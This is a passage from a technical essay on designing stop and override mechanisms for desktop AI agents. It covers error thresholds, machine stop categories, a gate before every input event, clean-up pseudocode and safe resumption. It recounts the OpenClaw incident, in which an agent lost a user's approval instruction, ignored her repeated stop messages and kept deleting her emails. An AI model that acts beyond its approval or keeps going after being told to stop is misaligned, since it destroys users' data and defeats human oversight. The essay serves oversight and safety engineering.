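Horvitz's paper also covers this case. LookOut's middle option was to ask the user what she wanted, and the equivalent for an override is to pause. Let D be the loss from pausing, which is the same whether or not the person wants control. Pausing is then better than continuing when p is above D / C_miss, and cancelling is better than pausing when p is above 1 − D / C_FA.

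If a pause lasts six seconds, or 0.1 minutes, the harness should pause before a payment when p is above about 0.08 percent and cancel when p is above 95 percent. It now pauses for both the bumped desk and the two-pixel drift, and cancels the payment after the grab. If all 1,200 movements happened just before payments, the pauses would take 110 minutes and the two mistaken cancellations another four, for a total of 114 minutes, compared with 314 for the best single-stage rule. During a scroll, pausing is worthwhile only if p is above 20 percent, so the harness would still ignore the bump and the drift.

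These figures optimistically assume that every pause ends correctly. A bookkeeper might nudge the mouse, see the agent pause, and then let go because she thinks she has stopped the payment. Because she hasn't confirmed that, the agent makes the payment six seconds later. One such mistake would add 120 minutes to the total and cancel more than half of the saving.

A safer design would resume automatically only before harmless actions. Before a payment, the harness would show that it has paused and wait for the user to choose whether to continue or stop. A bumped desk can then hold up the filing until she gets back from lunch, as it did with a single-stage rule, but that delay is usually worth accepting for payments.

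### Steering overrides in cars

Carmakers face a similar problem, because a driver who rests a hand on the steering wheel may not want to take over from the automation. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. The driver's steering input must override the system when it exceeds a threshold designed to prevent accidental overrides. The threshold must specify a force and a duration, and it must vary with signs of the driver's attentiveness, such as whether she is looking at the road. Manufacturers choose the numbers and must justify them to the technical service that assesses the car.

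The same regulation requires an off switch with protection against accidental use, such as a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs. If the driver presses the brake or accelerator beyond a threshold, the car asks them to take over, which resembles the first stage of a two-stage response. If the driver brakes harder than the system, this directly overrides its speed control.

Limiting the effort needed to override a system guards against misses. Regulation No. 79, another United Nations rule, requires that a driver be able to override automatic emergency steering with no more than 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to lift five kilograms. The equivalent for an agent would be a limit on how far the mouse must move before the agent yields, so that no sensitivity setting could require the bookkeeper to drag the mouse across the whole desk.

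Accidental overrides have contributed to crashes. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, investigated Tesla's Autopilot, which combines automatic steering with cruise control. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports 111 crashes in which the driver appeared to have switched off the steering without meaning to or without realising it. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept moving and left its lane. Of the 55 crashes NHTSA analysed in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. The agency recorded no deaths in these crashes.

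The 111 crashes made up about a quarter of the 467 that NHTSA considered relevant. This share isn't a false-alarm rate, because NHTSA doesn't report how many accidental overrides ended without a crash or how many drivers tried to override the system and failed.

The crashes do illustrate a danger for agents. Tesla's system gave up one control and kept another while the driver may have thought both were still working. An agent that stops clicking but keeps typing would be in a similar state, so the harness should stop all of the agent's input together and make the stop obvious. Regulation No. 157 requires a visual signal when the system switches off, and usually a sound as well.

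However, a false alarm does much less harm on a desktop than in a car. When a false alarm switches off a car's automated steering, the car is still moving at motorway speed, whereas stopping an agent usually just leaves the accounting program idle. An override for an agent should therefore be more sensitive than one for a car.

Regulation No. 157 also allows the car to reduce or suppress the driver's input if that input would cause an imminent collision. An override for an agent shouldn't have this exception, because an error in the software's judgement would leave the person unable to stop the agent.

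### Palm rejection on touchscreens

Tablets have to distinguish a pen from the hand resting beside it. *Probabilistic palm rejection using spatiotemporal touch features and iterative classification* (Schwarz, Xiao and colleagues, 2014) reports that its method let through 0.016 accidental palm touches per pen stroke, or about one every 63 strokes, and correctly accepted 98 percent of pen inputs.

A 2 percent miss rate is tolerable in a drawing program, where the user can repeat the stroke. In an override, the agent would miss one in 50 attempts to stop it, perhaps just before a payment. The figures also can't be used to predict how well an override would work, because a palm and a pen tip touch the screen differently, whereas an accidental mouse movement can look exactly like the start of a deliberate one.

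The method is more useful than the numbers. According to a claim in the patent of the same title, the software classifies each touch as soon as it arrives, then reclassifies it repeatedly over a short time window. A harness could do the same with mouse movement. A drawing program can show a mark at once and erase it if the touch turns out to be a palm, but a harness can't take back a click on "Pay", so it should hold the click until it has classified the movement.

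### Repeated false alarms

People tired of false alarms may turn the protection off. Another user with an erratic mouse, writing under the same subject line as Heskett, asked for a way to exclude all mouse movement from idle detection. In the forum thread *Does anyone here know how to disable palm detection on libinput?*, a laptop owner wanted to switch off palm detection because it created dead zones at the edges of the touchpad. These two complaints don't show how common the reaction is.

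NHTSA identified a related problem in Tesla's Autopilot, which resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering and then switched its own steering off. The agency concluded that this could discourage drivers from getting involved at all. Other carmakers' systems that it tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. A bookkeeper who has to restart the whole task after each small correction may likewise stop correcting the agent.

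The formula can include this effect. Suppose each false alarm carries a 1 percent chance that the bookkeeper turns the override off, and that she eventually spends ten hours repairing mistakes from the resulting misses. This adds six minutes to the expected time lost to each false alarm, for a total of eight. The threshold before a payment rises from 1.6 to 6.25 percent, so the harness should no longer stop for a bumped desk.

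Pausing briefly is better than ignoring the bump, as long as the pause doesn't open a dialog each time. Products should also let people reduce the sensitivity without turning off the override, and should keep the reserved stop key working at every setting.

### A test that would measure the error rates

Nobody appears to have published miss or false-alarm rates for physical overrides of desktop agents. Among the closest studies, *AgentHijack* (2026) includes simulated accidental touches of the mouse or keyboard among the disturbances in its benchmark, but it tests how robust the agent is to them, not whether a harness can tell them from an attempt to take control.

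*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) evaluates a program that takes a new screenshot just before each click and aborts if the screen has changed too much. It caused no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but with so few trials, the true rate could still be nearly 10 percent. The program stopped every attack of one type and almost none of another, so a low false-alarm rate does not mean that it misses few attacks.

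Measuring overrides would require a study of people at work. For example, 30 people could each spend four hours at a computer where an agent files invoices in a dummy accounting system. The researchers would plant about ten mistakes per person, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, so that people have reasons to step in. They would also arrange ordinary disturbances, such as a colleague setting down a heavy folder beside the mouse.

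During this first phase, mouse movement wouldn't stop the agent. The software would record all physical input, along with the action the agent was about to take. About every ten minutes, participants would watch a recording of the screen and explain what they had meant by each movement. The researchers could then replay the log with different settings for distance, duration and quiet period, and plot the trade-off curve from one set of data.

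The replay would be reliable only for the start of each attempt, because people push the mouse harder when the agent doesn't respond. A second phase would therefore test the best settings with the override switched on.

The study should report misses as a share of attempts to take control, and false alarms per hour of agent work. If an override missed none of 300 attempts, its miss rate would be below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If it had no false alarms in 120 hours, its false alarm rate would be below about one every 40 hours, with the same confidence. The real uncertainty would be somewhat larger, since attempts by the same person tend to be similar.

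The researchers should report results separately for mice and touchpads, for foreground and background work, and for harmless and irreversible actions. An average could hide an override that works well during scrolling but fails before payments. The researchers could then leave the agent with the participants for a few months and count how many turn off the override.

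## Stopping an agent in the middle of an action

Once the harness determines that the bookkeeper wants control, it has to stop the agent partway through dragging invoice seventeen, with the left mouse button down and three more actions queued. It could freeze everything as it is, finish the drag first, or put the file back where it came from. Engineers who design processors, operating systems and factory machines have faced similar choices, and their solutions apply fairly well to agents.

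### Interrupts, signals and threads

A processor deals with urgent events through interrupts. When a keyboard or network card sends an interrupt, the processor suspends the running program, handles the event and returns to the program. Software can mask most interrupts, which postpones them while it runs code that shouldn't be interrupted. The exception is the non-maskable interrupt, which hardware uses for emergencies such as a memory fault.

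A stop message in the chat window takes effect only when the model processes it. The model should not be able to delay or block a physical override. The harness may still need to postpone a stop for a few milliseconds. For example, stopping between the press and release of a mouse click would leave the button down.

Linux, macOS and other Unix-like systems let one program send another a signal. SIGTERM requests that a program exit, and the program can save its work first or ignore the request. SIGKILL ends the program immediately, and the program can't ignore it or clean up first. If the bookkeeper kills the harness this way during a drag, the harness can't send the button release, and the mouse button may stay down after the harness exits. An override can do what administrators often do, which is to send SIGTERM first and SIGKILL a few seconds later if the program is still running.

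Under the POSIX standard, one thread, or strand of work within a program, can cancel another. With deferred cancellation, the thread keeps running until it reaches a cancellation point, such as a call that waits for data. Asynchronous cancellation can end it at any moment, even halfway through updating a record. A thread can register clean-up handlers, which are functions that run if it is cancelled and close whatever it left open.

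Deferred cancellation with clean-up handlers suits an agent best, as long as the cancellation points come often enough. The harness can check for a stop request before each mouse or keyboard event, and each time it presses a button, it can record how to release that button safely.

### Stop categories for machines

Machine builders classify stops by what happens to the machine's power. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, summarises the three stop categories in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The last column gives the nearest equivalent for an agent.

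| Category | What the machine does | What an agent's harness could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately and stops without control | Die at once, possibly with a key or button still down |
| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | Cancel the drag, release all keys, then give up access to the desktop |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps its power | Cancel the drag, release all keys, and keep the task ready to resume |

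A category 2 stop suits ordinary mouse movement, which may be a false alarm. The reserved stop key should trigger a category 1 stop, since the person has clearly asked the agent to stop. Category 0 is the fallback when the harness no longer responds. The standard generally requires emergency stops to be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment.

Cutting the power isn't always the safest choice. *Physical AI* points out that a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems compliant with safety rules, describes a machine that first continues its current action until it reaches a safe intermediate state, such as returning a patient to a supported position. It makes a controlled stop if it can't hand over control in time, and an emergency stop if it breaches a hard safety limit.

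A desktop agent needs a much tighter limit on finishing its current action. Suppose it has entered the debit half of a bookkeeping entry but not the credit half. Finishing the entry would balance the books, but the bookkeeper may have grabbed the mouse because the entry was wrong. During a stop, the harness should therefore cancel pending actions and release any keys or mouse buttons it is holding, but never continue the task. It can tell the bookkeeper that the entry is incomplete and let her decide.

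*ARC-2* also quotes a rule from ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, that an emergency stop must not substitute for other safeguards. Likewise, an agent with a good override should still ask the user before making a payment.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, couldn't stop an agent from deleting her emails. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps. Yue had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. She explained that this instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compact its context, condensing the earlier conversation to make room, and it lost the instruction (quoted in Willison, 2026).

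Yue was following the agent on her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands to clear out old emails. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, stopped it by killing all the processes there.

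Both of Yue's controls relied on the model to follow instructions. Her request for approval existed only in the model's context, so it disappeared when the context shrank. Her stop messages apparently reached the agent as ordinary chat. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on Yue's account, which explains how the approval request was lost but not why the stop messages failed.

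One likely reason is the way OpenClaw delivers messages. According to *Steering queue*, a later page of OpenClaw's documentation, a message sent during a task waits until the current batch of tool calls has finished, and the harness then adds it to the model's next request. If OpenClaw already worked this way in February, each message had to wait for the running commands to finish, and one of those commands included a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Even after a message reached the model, whether the agent stopped depended on how the model responded.

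OpenClaw (2026) responded in version 2026.2.24 by adding "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to its list of phrases that abort a task. The software checks for these phrases, so stopping no longer depends on the model. The release notes describe this as an expansion of the list, so some shorter phrase might have worked for Yue. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now also lists "stop don't do anything".

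In OpenClaw, a stop phrase has to be the whole message. At least under the default settings, "stop, you're deleting the wrong emails" would go to the model as an ordinary message. People in a panic are likely to explain what is wrong, so a list of phrases is less dependable than a key press or a mouse movement. OpenClaw also has a setting that makes any new message abort the current task. Users then don't have to remember a phrase, but the agent also stops whenever they add a detail.

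The harness has to apply a stop to every tool the agent can use. Yue's agent was running terminal commands, so an override that blocked only its mouse and keyboard events would have let it continue even after she reached the Mac mini and grabbed the mouse.

### Four things to halt

A complete stop covers the model's current answer, the queued actions, the action under way and any programs the agent has started.

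The model's answer is the easiest part to stop, because it has no effect until the harness acts on it. Cancelling the request saves money, but an answer may already be on its way. The harness can number its stops, attach the current number to each request, and reject any answer to a request with an old number. A late answer then can't restart the agent, even if the bookkeeper has since returned control.

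The harness can delete the queued actions, but stopping the action under way is harder because one action for the model may consist of many events for the operating system. Typing a 16-letter supplier name takes at least 32 events, a press and a release for each letter. Anthropic's key action can repeat a key up to 100 times, enough to delete a sentence if the key is Backspace.

Programs that the agent has started may keep running after the agent has stopped. On Unix-like systems, killing a program doesn't automatically kill the programs it launched, so the harness should start them in a group that it can stop together. Windows has a similar feature called job objects. According to OpenClaw's documentation, users should instead ask the agent to kill its background processes, which makes this part of the stop another soft interrupt.

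The harness should stop only programs that it launched for the task, and it should send them an exit request before killing them. Killing the accounting program could lose the bookkeeper's unsaved work, and killing a program that is writing a file could damage the file. The harness can't recall a payment that the bank has already accepted, so a stop message should show her any such payment.

### A gate before every event

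The simplest method, checking for a stop once per round of the agent loop just before the harness calls the model, catches the stop too late. Suppose the model takes five seconds to answer and the harness takes three to carry out the resulting batch of actions. If the bookkeeper moves the mouse just after the check, the agent carries on for eight seconds, long enough to file the invoice, fill in the form and submit it.

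Checking again when the answer arrives catches input from the first five seconds of the cycle but not the last three. If she moves the mouse at a random moment in the cycle, there is a three in eight chance that the batch has already started. The delay can be far longer than three seconds, since a single action can hold down a key for five minutes.

The harness should have a gate, a check for a stop request immediately before it sends each event. If the agent types 20 letters a second, a stop takes effect within about a twentieth of a second, leaving the supplier's name half-typed. The bookkeeper can see the partial name, and it is harmless until someone submits the form. The harness should leave it there, because deleting it would require more keystrokes while she is trying to type.

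A stop also has to be able to interrupt the harness while it waits. Many simple programs pause by putting the thread to sleep for a fixed time, and a sleeping thread can't check for a stop. When the agent asks to hold a key for 300 seconds, the harness should wait until either the 300 seconds pass or a stop arrives.

A small gap remains between checking the gate and sending the event, but a lock can limit the damage to one event. The harness holds the lock while it checks and sends, and the clean-up has to wait for the lock before it starts. The listener that detects the bookkeeper's movement should only record the stop and return, without waiting for the lock, because Windows removes slow listeners.

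The gate can't take back events that the harness has already sent. If the accounting program freezes for two seconds, 40 letters could pile up in its queue and appear after the screen shows "Stopped". The harness can reduce this by pausing when a program stops responding.

### How large each step should be

On Windows, the harness can send several input events in one call to SendInput, which prevents the user's input from landing between them. This protects short combinations such as Ctrl+S, but it also means the harness can't stop the sequence partway through, even if it has sent all the keystrokes for a whole form.

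A call is best limited to the smallest group of events that begins and ends with nothing held down, such as one click or the press and release of one letter. Splitting a click is particularly risky because most on-screen buttons respond when the mouse button is released. If the harness stopped between the press and release on "Submit", releasing the mouse button during clean-up would submit the form.

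An agent usually can't send a whole drag in one SendInput call, because programs need time to register the movement. Microsoft explains that a sender who wants real delays between events has to call SendInput separately for each one. Separate calls allow a check at each step of the drag, but they also mean the agent can be stopped while the mouse button is down.

SendInput doesn't reset the keyboard, so the harness also has to allow for keys the bookkeeper is already holding. Microsoft recommends checking the keyboard's state first. SendInput returns the number of events it inserted, which lets the harness keep an accurate list of what it has pressed.

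### Batch actions and held buttons

Anthropic's documentation specifies that the harness runs the actions in a batch in order and skips the rest if one fails, because later actions usually depend on earlier ones. For example, typing a supplier's name makes sense only if the click before it selected the right field. Anthropic also recommends that any human confirmation come before each action, since a batch can complete a multistep task in one turn.

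The code that handles failures can also handle interruptions by the user, so the developer doesn't have to write a separate handler. A developer can also limit Claude to one action per response, which leaves no queue of actions to cancel. However, the agent then needs a separate call to the model for every click, and a single action can still last for minutes.

Skipping the rest of a batch can cause harm. Suppose the model drags an invoice with four actions: move to the file, press the left button, move to the folder, and release. If the second movement fails or the bookkeeper interrupts it, the harness skips the release and the button stays down. Anthropic's sample code has no clean-up for this case, so developers have to add it.

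The harness should keep its own list of every key and button it has pressed and not yet released. Letting go of everything on the list isn't always enough, because releasing a button can complete an action:

| What the agent is holding | What a plain release does | Safer clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl or Shift | Returns the keyboard to normal | Release it at once |
| A file in mid-drag | Drops the file under the pointer | Cancel the drag, then release |
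| A slider or drawing tool | Sets the value or finishes the line | Release, then offer to undo the change |
| The mouse button on "Submit" | Submits the form | Move off the button, then release |

These clean-up events have to bypass the gate, because a harness that blocked all of its own input after a stop would also block the release and cause the problem it was meant to prevent.

### The invoice in mid-drag

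Releasing the mouse button over the suppliers' folders could file invoice seventeen under the wrong supplier, and the bookkeeper might not notice. According to Microsoft, Windows checks for changes in the keyboard and mouse buttons during a standard drag-and-drop operation. It drops the file if the user has released the button and cancels the operation if she has pressed Esc. The harness should therefore send Esc before releasing the button.

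An agent might hold Ctrl while dragging a file, as people do, to copy it instead of moving it. The harness should release any such keys before it sends Esc, because Ctrl+Esc normally opens the Start menu. It should also send Esc only during a drag, since otherwise the key might close the accounting form and lose its contents.

This sketch builds on the detection algorithm described earlier, which tags each of the agent's events. The 50 milliseconds are only an example.

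```
stop_number = 0            # rises by one at every stop
held_keys = empty list     # keys the agent has pressed and not released
held_button = none

perform(action, number):   # number = stop_number when the model was called
    for each step in action:
        lock:
            if number is not stop_number:
                return "interrupted" and the steps already sent
            send the step with the session's tag
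            update held_keys and held_button
        wait as long as the step requires, or until stop_number changes
    return "done"

on_stop():                 # the override rule calls this; returns immediately
    add 1 to stop_number
    wake the clean-up thread

clean_up():
    lock:                  # these tagged events bypass the gate
        release every key in held_keys
        if held_button is dragging something:
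            press and release Esc
            wait 50 ms
        else if held_button is down on a control:
            move the pointer off the control
        release held_button
    cancel the request to the model
    discard queued actions
    stop programs that the agent started for this task
    check whether the file is still in its original folder
    tell the user what stopped and what may have changed
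```

The short wait after Esc gives the program time to end the drag before the button release arrives. Programs can handle the two events differently, so sending them together might still drop the file in some of them. But the bookkeeper might click during those 50 milliseconds, and releasing her own button could drop the file.

Checking the file's location catches the cases where cancelling fails. If invoice seventeen has moved, the harness can show her the old and new folders and offer to move it back. It shouldn't move the file back without asking, since she may have dropped it there on purpose after taking over.

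Claude Code keeps its stop key, Esc, from reaching other programs, so pressing it during a drag stops Claude but does not directly cancel the drag. To cancel the drag, a harness with this design has to send its own Esc, tagged so that its listener can recognise it and not treat it as another request to stop.

A better solution is to avoid dragging the file. The harness can give the agent a tool that moves it with a single operating system command. Within one disk, such a move normally either completes or has no effect, so the bookkeeper can't interrupt it halfway.

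### Reporting the interruption to the model

If the task is to continue later, the model needs a record of what happened. Anthropic's API rejects a request that omits the result of any action in a batch. The harness reports the failed action as an error with a description and marks each skipped action with a fixed sentence: "Not executed: an earlier computer action in this turn failed."

Anthropic doesn't provide wording for an interruption by the user. The fixed sentence alone would be misleading, because Claude responds to a failure by making a new plan. It might conclude that the folder was slow to open, then drag invoice seventeen there again, even though the bookkeeper had stopped the drag because it was the wrong folder.

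The developer can put the explanation in the error for the first action that didn't finish. For the interrupted drag, the error could read: "The user took control during this drag. The harness cancelled it and the file is in its original folder. Do not retry without the user's permission." For interrupted typing, the error should include how many letters reached the form. The later actions can keep Anthropic's fixed sentence, which is accurate enough once the earlier error has explained the cause.

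The harness stops the agent before the model reads this message, and should send the message only if the bookkeeper hands the task back. If the model misinterprets the message, the agent may resume badly, but the mistake can't prevent the original stop.

### Cancelling actions when the screen changes

NightWatch, the program from *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* that discarded a click on the wrong colour, wraps an unmodified agent. It is a good test of whether a harness can cancel a model's work without ruining the task.

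A small model with 0.8 billion parameters watches the screen at ten frames a second. A simple comparison of pixels first detects whether anything has changed. The small model then answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the button the agent wants to click is still there. It gives each answer as a probability, and ordinary code compares the probabilities with thresholds to choose between three interventions:

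- If a dialog, an error or a different page appears while the agent is reasoning, with a probability of at least 50 percent, NightWatch cancels the reasoning and starts again from the current screen.
- If the target of a finished action has probably gone, changed or been covered, NightWatch discards the action. The threshold is 80 percent.
- After an action, NightWatch wakes the agent as soon as the screen has settled, instead of waiting for a fixed time. This requires a probability of 99 percent.

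On 100 tasks from the OSWorld-Verified benchmark, NightWatch cut the time spent outside the model's reasoning from 197 to 133 seconds per task. The share of actions based on an outdated screen fell from 17.4 to 8.3 percent. The agent completed 68.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 66.3 percent without NightWatch, a difference well within the variation between runs.

NightWatch saved time mostly by waking the agent sooner. It cancelled the agent's reasoning about once every two OSWorld tasks and discarded an action about once every 33. A set of 49 web tasks in which the page changes by itself is a better test of cancellation. On those tasks, success rose from 39.5 to 44.2 percent with a large model but didn't change with a smaller one. Without the check that discards actions, the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6 to 15.9 percent, which is good evidence for checking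 just before an action.

The reasoning that NightWatch discarded when it cancelled took only 2.5 seconds per OSWorld task with the large model, out of a total of about ten minutes. A harness that cancels the model's answer whenever the user nudges the mouse would probably also waste little computing time, although the interruptions could still annoy the user.

NightWatch wouldn't work as a physical override. It treats a moving mouse pointer as a trivial change, like a blinking text cursor or a clock, so a user could move the mouse without stopping the agent. If the user opened another window, NightWatch might cancel the agent's reasoning, but the agent would immediately start again from the new screen and could even try to bring its own window back to the front.

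NightWatch's limits on cancellation are also unsuitable when a person is trying to stop the agent. In each step, it interrupts the reasoning at most twice and discards at most two actions. This keeps a constantly changing screen from blocking the agent forever, but a person's third attempt to stop the agent should still work. NightWatch also checks an action only before it starts, so it couldn't interrupt a drag halfway.

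NightWatch's error message for the web tasks is also wrong for handling a person's stop. The model reads that the screen changed and that it should decide again and try a different action. If a user had stopped the agent, this message would encourage it to find another way to do what she had just prevented. The two systems would work well together, with NightWatch catching actions that a screen change has made obsolete and the gate stopping the agent when its user intervenes.

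### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, will require high-risk AI systems to have a stop function. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it halt in a safe state. They must also be able to override or reverse its output.

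The requirement doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and at 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are high-risk under Annex I because of the products they belong to. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for changing the timetable.

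Systems on the market before those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

An agent that only files invoices probably isn't high-risk, but the same agent could be if an employer used it to screen job applicants, a use listed in Annex III. A physical override could count as a "similar procedure", but a conventional button could also satisfy the rule.

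Article 14 doesn't define a safe state or set a maximum time for reaching it. *ARC-2* contrasts the article's wording with an immediate cut in power. That reading makes sense for a desktop agent, because a harness that exited immediately and left the mouse button down would have halted, but hardly in a safe state. A chat message telling the model to stop would be an even weaker way to comply, because the model can ignore it and the system might not halt at all.

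## Handing control back and resuming the task

Suppose the harness has cancelled the drag, the bookkeeper has worked at her computer for five minutes, and she now wants the agent to file the other twenty-three invoices. The agent can't simply carry out the next action in its old plan. She has changed the screen, the harness may have no record of whether the agent's last click took effect, and something in the old plan may have made her grab the mouse.

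### What can go wrong if the agent just continues

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* defines an action as "stale" if it made sense on the screenshot the model saw but doesn't make sense on the screen where the harness carries it out. For example, if the bookkeeper closes the accounting form after the screenshot, a click on the form's first field is stale.

Agents have trouble keeping track of screen changes even when nobody takes over. According to *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), most agents base each action on what they saw before they started reasoning, and don't revise an unfinished decision when the screen changes. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) examines 335 failures and traces 88 of them to information about the screen that was false, out of date or about the wrong element.

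An action can also make sense on the new screen and still be wrong. If the bookkeeper has already entered an invoice by hand, an empty form will accept it again, so a harness that only checks whether the form is still there won't prevent a duplicate.

The agent also may not know whether its last click before the takeover worked. If it clicked "Submit", the accounting program may have saved or rejected the entry, or may still be waiting for its server. Clicking again could create a duplicate, and moving on could leave the invoice out of the accounts.

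### A resumption procedure

The harness can deal with most of this if it keeps a log from the start of the task:

1. Before sending an action, the harness logs it as intended. It changes this to "sent" when the operating system has accepted the events, and to "confirmed" only after observing the effect, such as a new entry in the accounts.
2. When the person takes over, the harness marks the actions it discards as cancelled and waits for a handback.
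3. After the handback, it takes a new screenshot and throws away all coordinates from before the takeover. It also checks relevant things that may be off the screen, such as the contents of the suppliers' folders.
4. It compares the result with its last observation before the takeover and lists the differences.
5. The model uses the differences to work out whether the person corrected, completed or abandoned the step she interrupted. If the evidence fits more than one of these, the agent asks her.
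6. The model makes a new plan from the original task, the current state of the computer and anything the person has told it.
7. If the new plan repeats an irreversible action that the harness never confirmed, the harness first checks whether the action already happened. If it can't find out, it asks the person.

The harness should log its intention to send a payment before sending it, because otherwise a crash between sending and logging could leave no record of the payment. If a crash leaves only an "intended" entry, the harness should treat the payment as possibly sent.

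The harness, not the model, should enforce the last step. It can block a second click on "Pay" for an invoice while the first click is unconfirmed, even if the model predicts with high confidence that the first one failed.

### Invoice seventeen

Suppose the model returned the click on "Submit" and the drag in one batch, so the harness took no screenshot between them. When the bookkeeper grabs the mouse, the log looks like this:

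| Action | Status in the log | What the harness does after the handback |
|---|---|---|
| Type the details of invoice seventeen | Confirmed | Nothing |
| Click "Submit" | Sent | Looks for the invoice in the accounts |
| Drag the file to the supplier's folder | Cancelled partway | Looks for the file |
| Click the first field of the form | Cancelled | Leaves it to the new plan |
| Type the next supplier's name | Cancelled | Leaves it to the new plan |

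The bookkeeper intervened because the agent had entered the invoice from Harlow Print under another supplier, Harlow Paper. She moves the file to Harlow Print's folder, changes the supplier in the accounts and hands back control.

Because the bookkeeper has changed the supplier, the harness will find nothing if it searches for the invoice number under Harlow Paper, and the agent might conclude that "Submit" failed and enter the invoice again. A search by invoice number and amount across all suppliers would find the corrected entry. The file is in a different folder from the one the agent was going to use, so the bookkeeper has corrected the step, and the agent can go on to invoice eighteen.

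If the user had dropped the file in Harlow Paper's folder, she would have completed the step for the agent. If the file were still in the download folder, the harness couldn't determine whether she had decided against filing it, left it for the agent or only stopped dragging it to read the number, so the agent would have to ask her.

An online accounting program may take a while to show a new entry, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the submission failed. The harness can wait and search again before asking the user. Some systems offer better protection against duplicates. They let the sender attach a unique reference, called an idempotency key, to each request, and they ignore a second request with the same key. An agent that clicks through a form usually can't attach a key, but the invoice number serves the same purpose if the accounting program rejects duplicate numbers.

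The agent may also have confused the two suppliers earlier, for example on invoice four. Agents are bad at finding such mistakes by themselves. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected failed runs by six models on 184 long desktop tasks. From these they built 2,250 situations, each with a single uncorrected error from up to 25 steps earlier, and had each model continue from its own errors. GPT 5.5 completed the task in 21.7 percent of its situations without help, 27.5 percent when told there was an error, and 42.0 percent when also told where it was.

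Without help, none of the six models recovered from an error made 25 steps earlier. The agents kept only their 20 latest screenshots, so they could no longer see the one where they went wrong. The error also had five more steps to spread than one made 20 steps earlier, but recovery had declined only gradually up to 20 steps.

Nobody took over from the agents in these tests, but the results suggest what a bookkeeper should tell the agent when handing back control. "You mixed up Harlow Print and Harlow Paper, check the earlier ones" should help far more than "you made a mistake". The harness can also log as text which supplier the agent used for each invoice, because the agent will no longer have the screenshots from invoice four. The bookkeeper should still check the repairs, since GPT 5.5 failed more than half the time even when it had the error's location.

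### Compensating actions

Database researchers faced a similar problem when a long job stopped halfway. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits such a job into shorter transactions, T1 to Tn. Each has a compensating transaction, C1 to Cn, that reverses its effect. If the job fails after Tj, the database runs the compensating transactions in reverse order, from Cj to C1. Other people can use the database between the job's transactions, so restoring an old copy would erase their work too.

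An agent's log could likewise list a compensating action next to each action. To compensate for filing an invoice, the harness moves the file back. A wrong entry in the accounts needs a reversing entry, which cancels the amount and leaves both entries on record. Compensating actions also have to run in reverse order. If the agent has entered an invoice and then marked it as paid, it has to reverse the payment record before the invoice entry that the record refers to.

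In a saga, the database compensates automatically. Doing the same after a takeover could undo the bookkeeper's own correction, so the harness should compensate only when she asks, and only after checking that the file or entry is still as the agent left it.

Some actions have no compensating action. The agent can send a second email to correct the first, but the client has already read the first one. Recovering a payment sent to the wrong supplier depends on the bank and the supplier. An agent should therefore leave such actions until last. It could enter all forty invoices, let the bookkeeper look through them, and only then make the payments.

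People also disagree about what a good repair looks like. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) showed people descriptions of harm that an agent had caused, each with two plans for dealing with it. Across 1,130 pairs of plans, people tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. But when two people judged the same pair, they agreed only slightly more often than by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

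The researchers trained a small model on these judgments to choose among ten recovery plans written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested it on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent has already done damage and has 15 or 50 steps to repair it. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of employees' personal data in a public chat channel. It deletes the message, checks who still has access, and shares the file in the right channel, but people may already have seen the data.

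Li and colleagues estimate that people would prefer the repairs guided by the trained model to those of Sonnet 4.5 alone 67 percent of the time. Both repairs in a comparison can be poor, so this figure doesn't measure how often the agent repaired the damage. They also assume that the harm has already been detected, which is true in a takeover because the bookkeeper is there and knows what went wrong. Since people disagree so much about repairs, the agent should show her one or two options and let her choose.

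### Resuming automatically or on request

The harness can resume automatically after a period without user input, as the monitor in axmcp does, or wait for an explicit "continue". A pause in input can mean different things from different people, since some participants in CowCorpus usually kept control to the end of the task and others consistently gave it back.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the person can take control without the robot's agreement, but control returns to the robot only if both agree. The same asymmetry makes sense on a desktop. The bookkeeper has to want the agent to resume, and the harness should keep the agent paused if, for example, the harness can no longer detect her mouse.

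The formula for when the agent should yield also works for when it should resume. If q is the probability that the user has finished, the agent should resume when q is greater than C_early / (C_early + C_wait). Here C_early is the harm from resuming while the user is still working, and C_wait is the time lost if the user has finished but forgot to click "continue".

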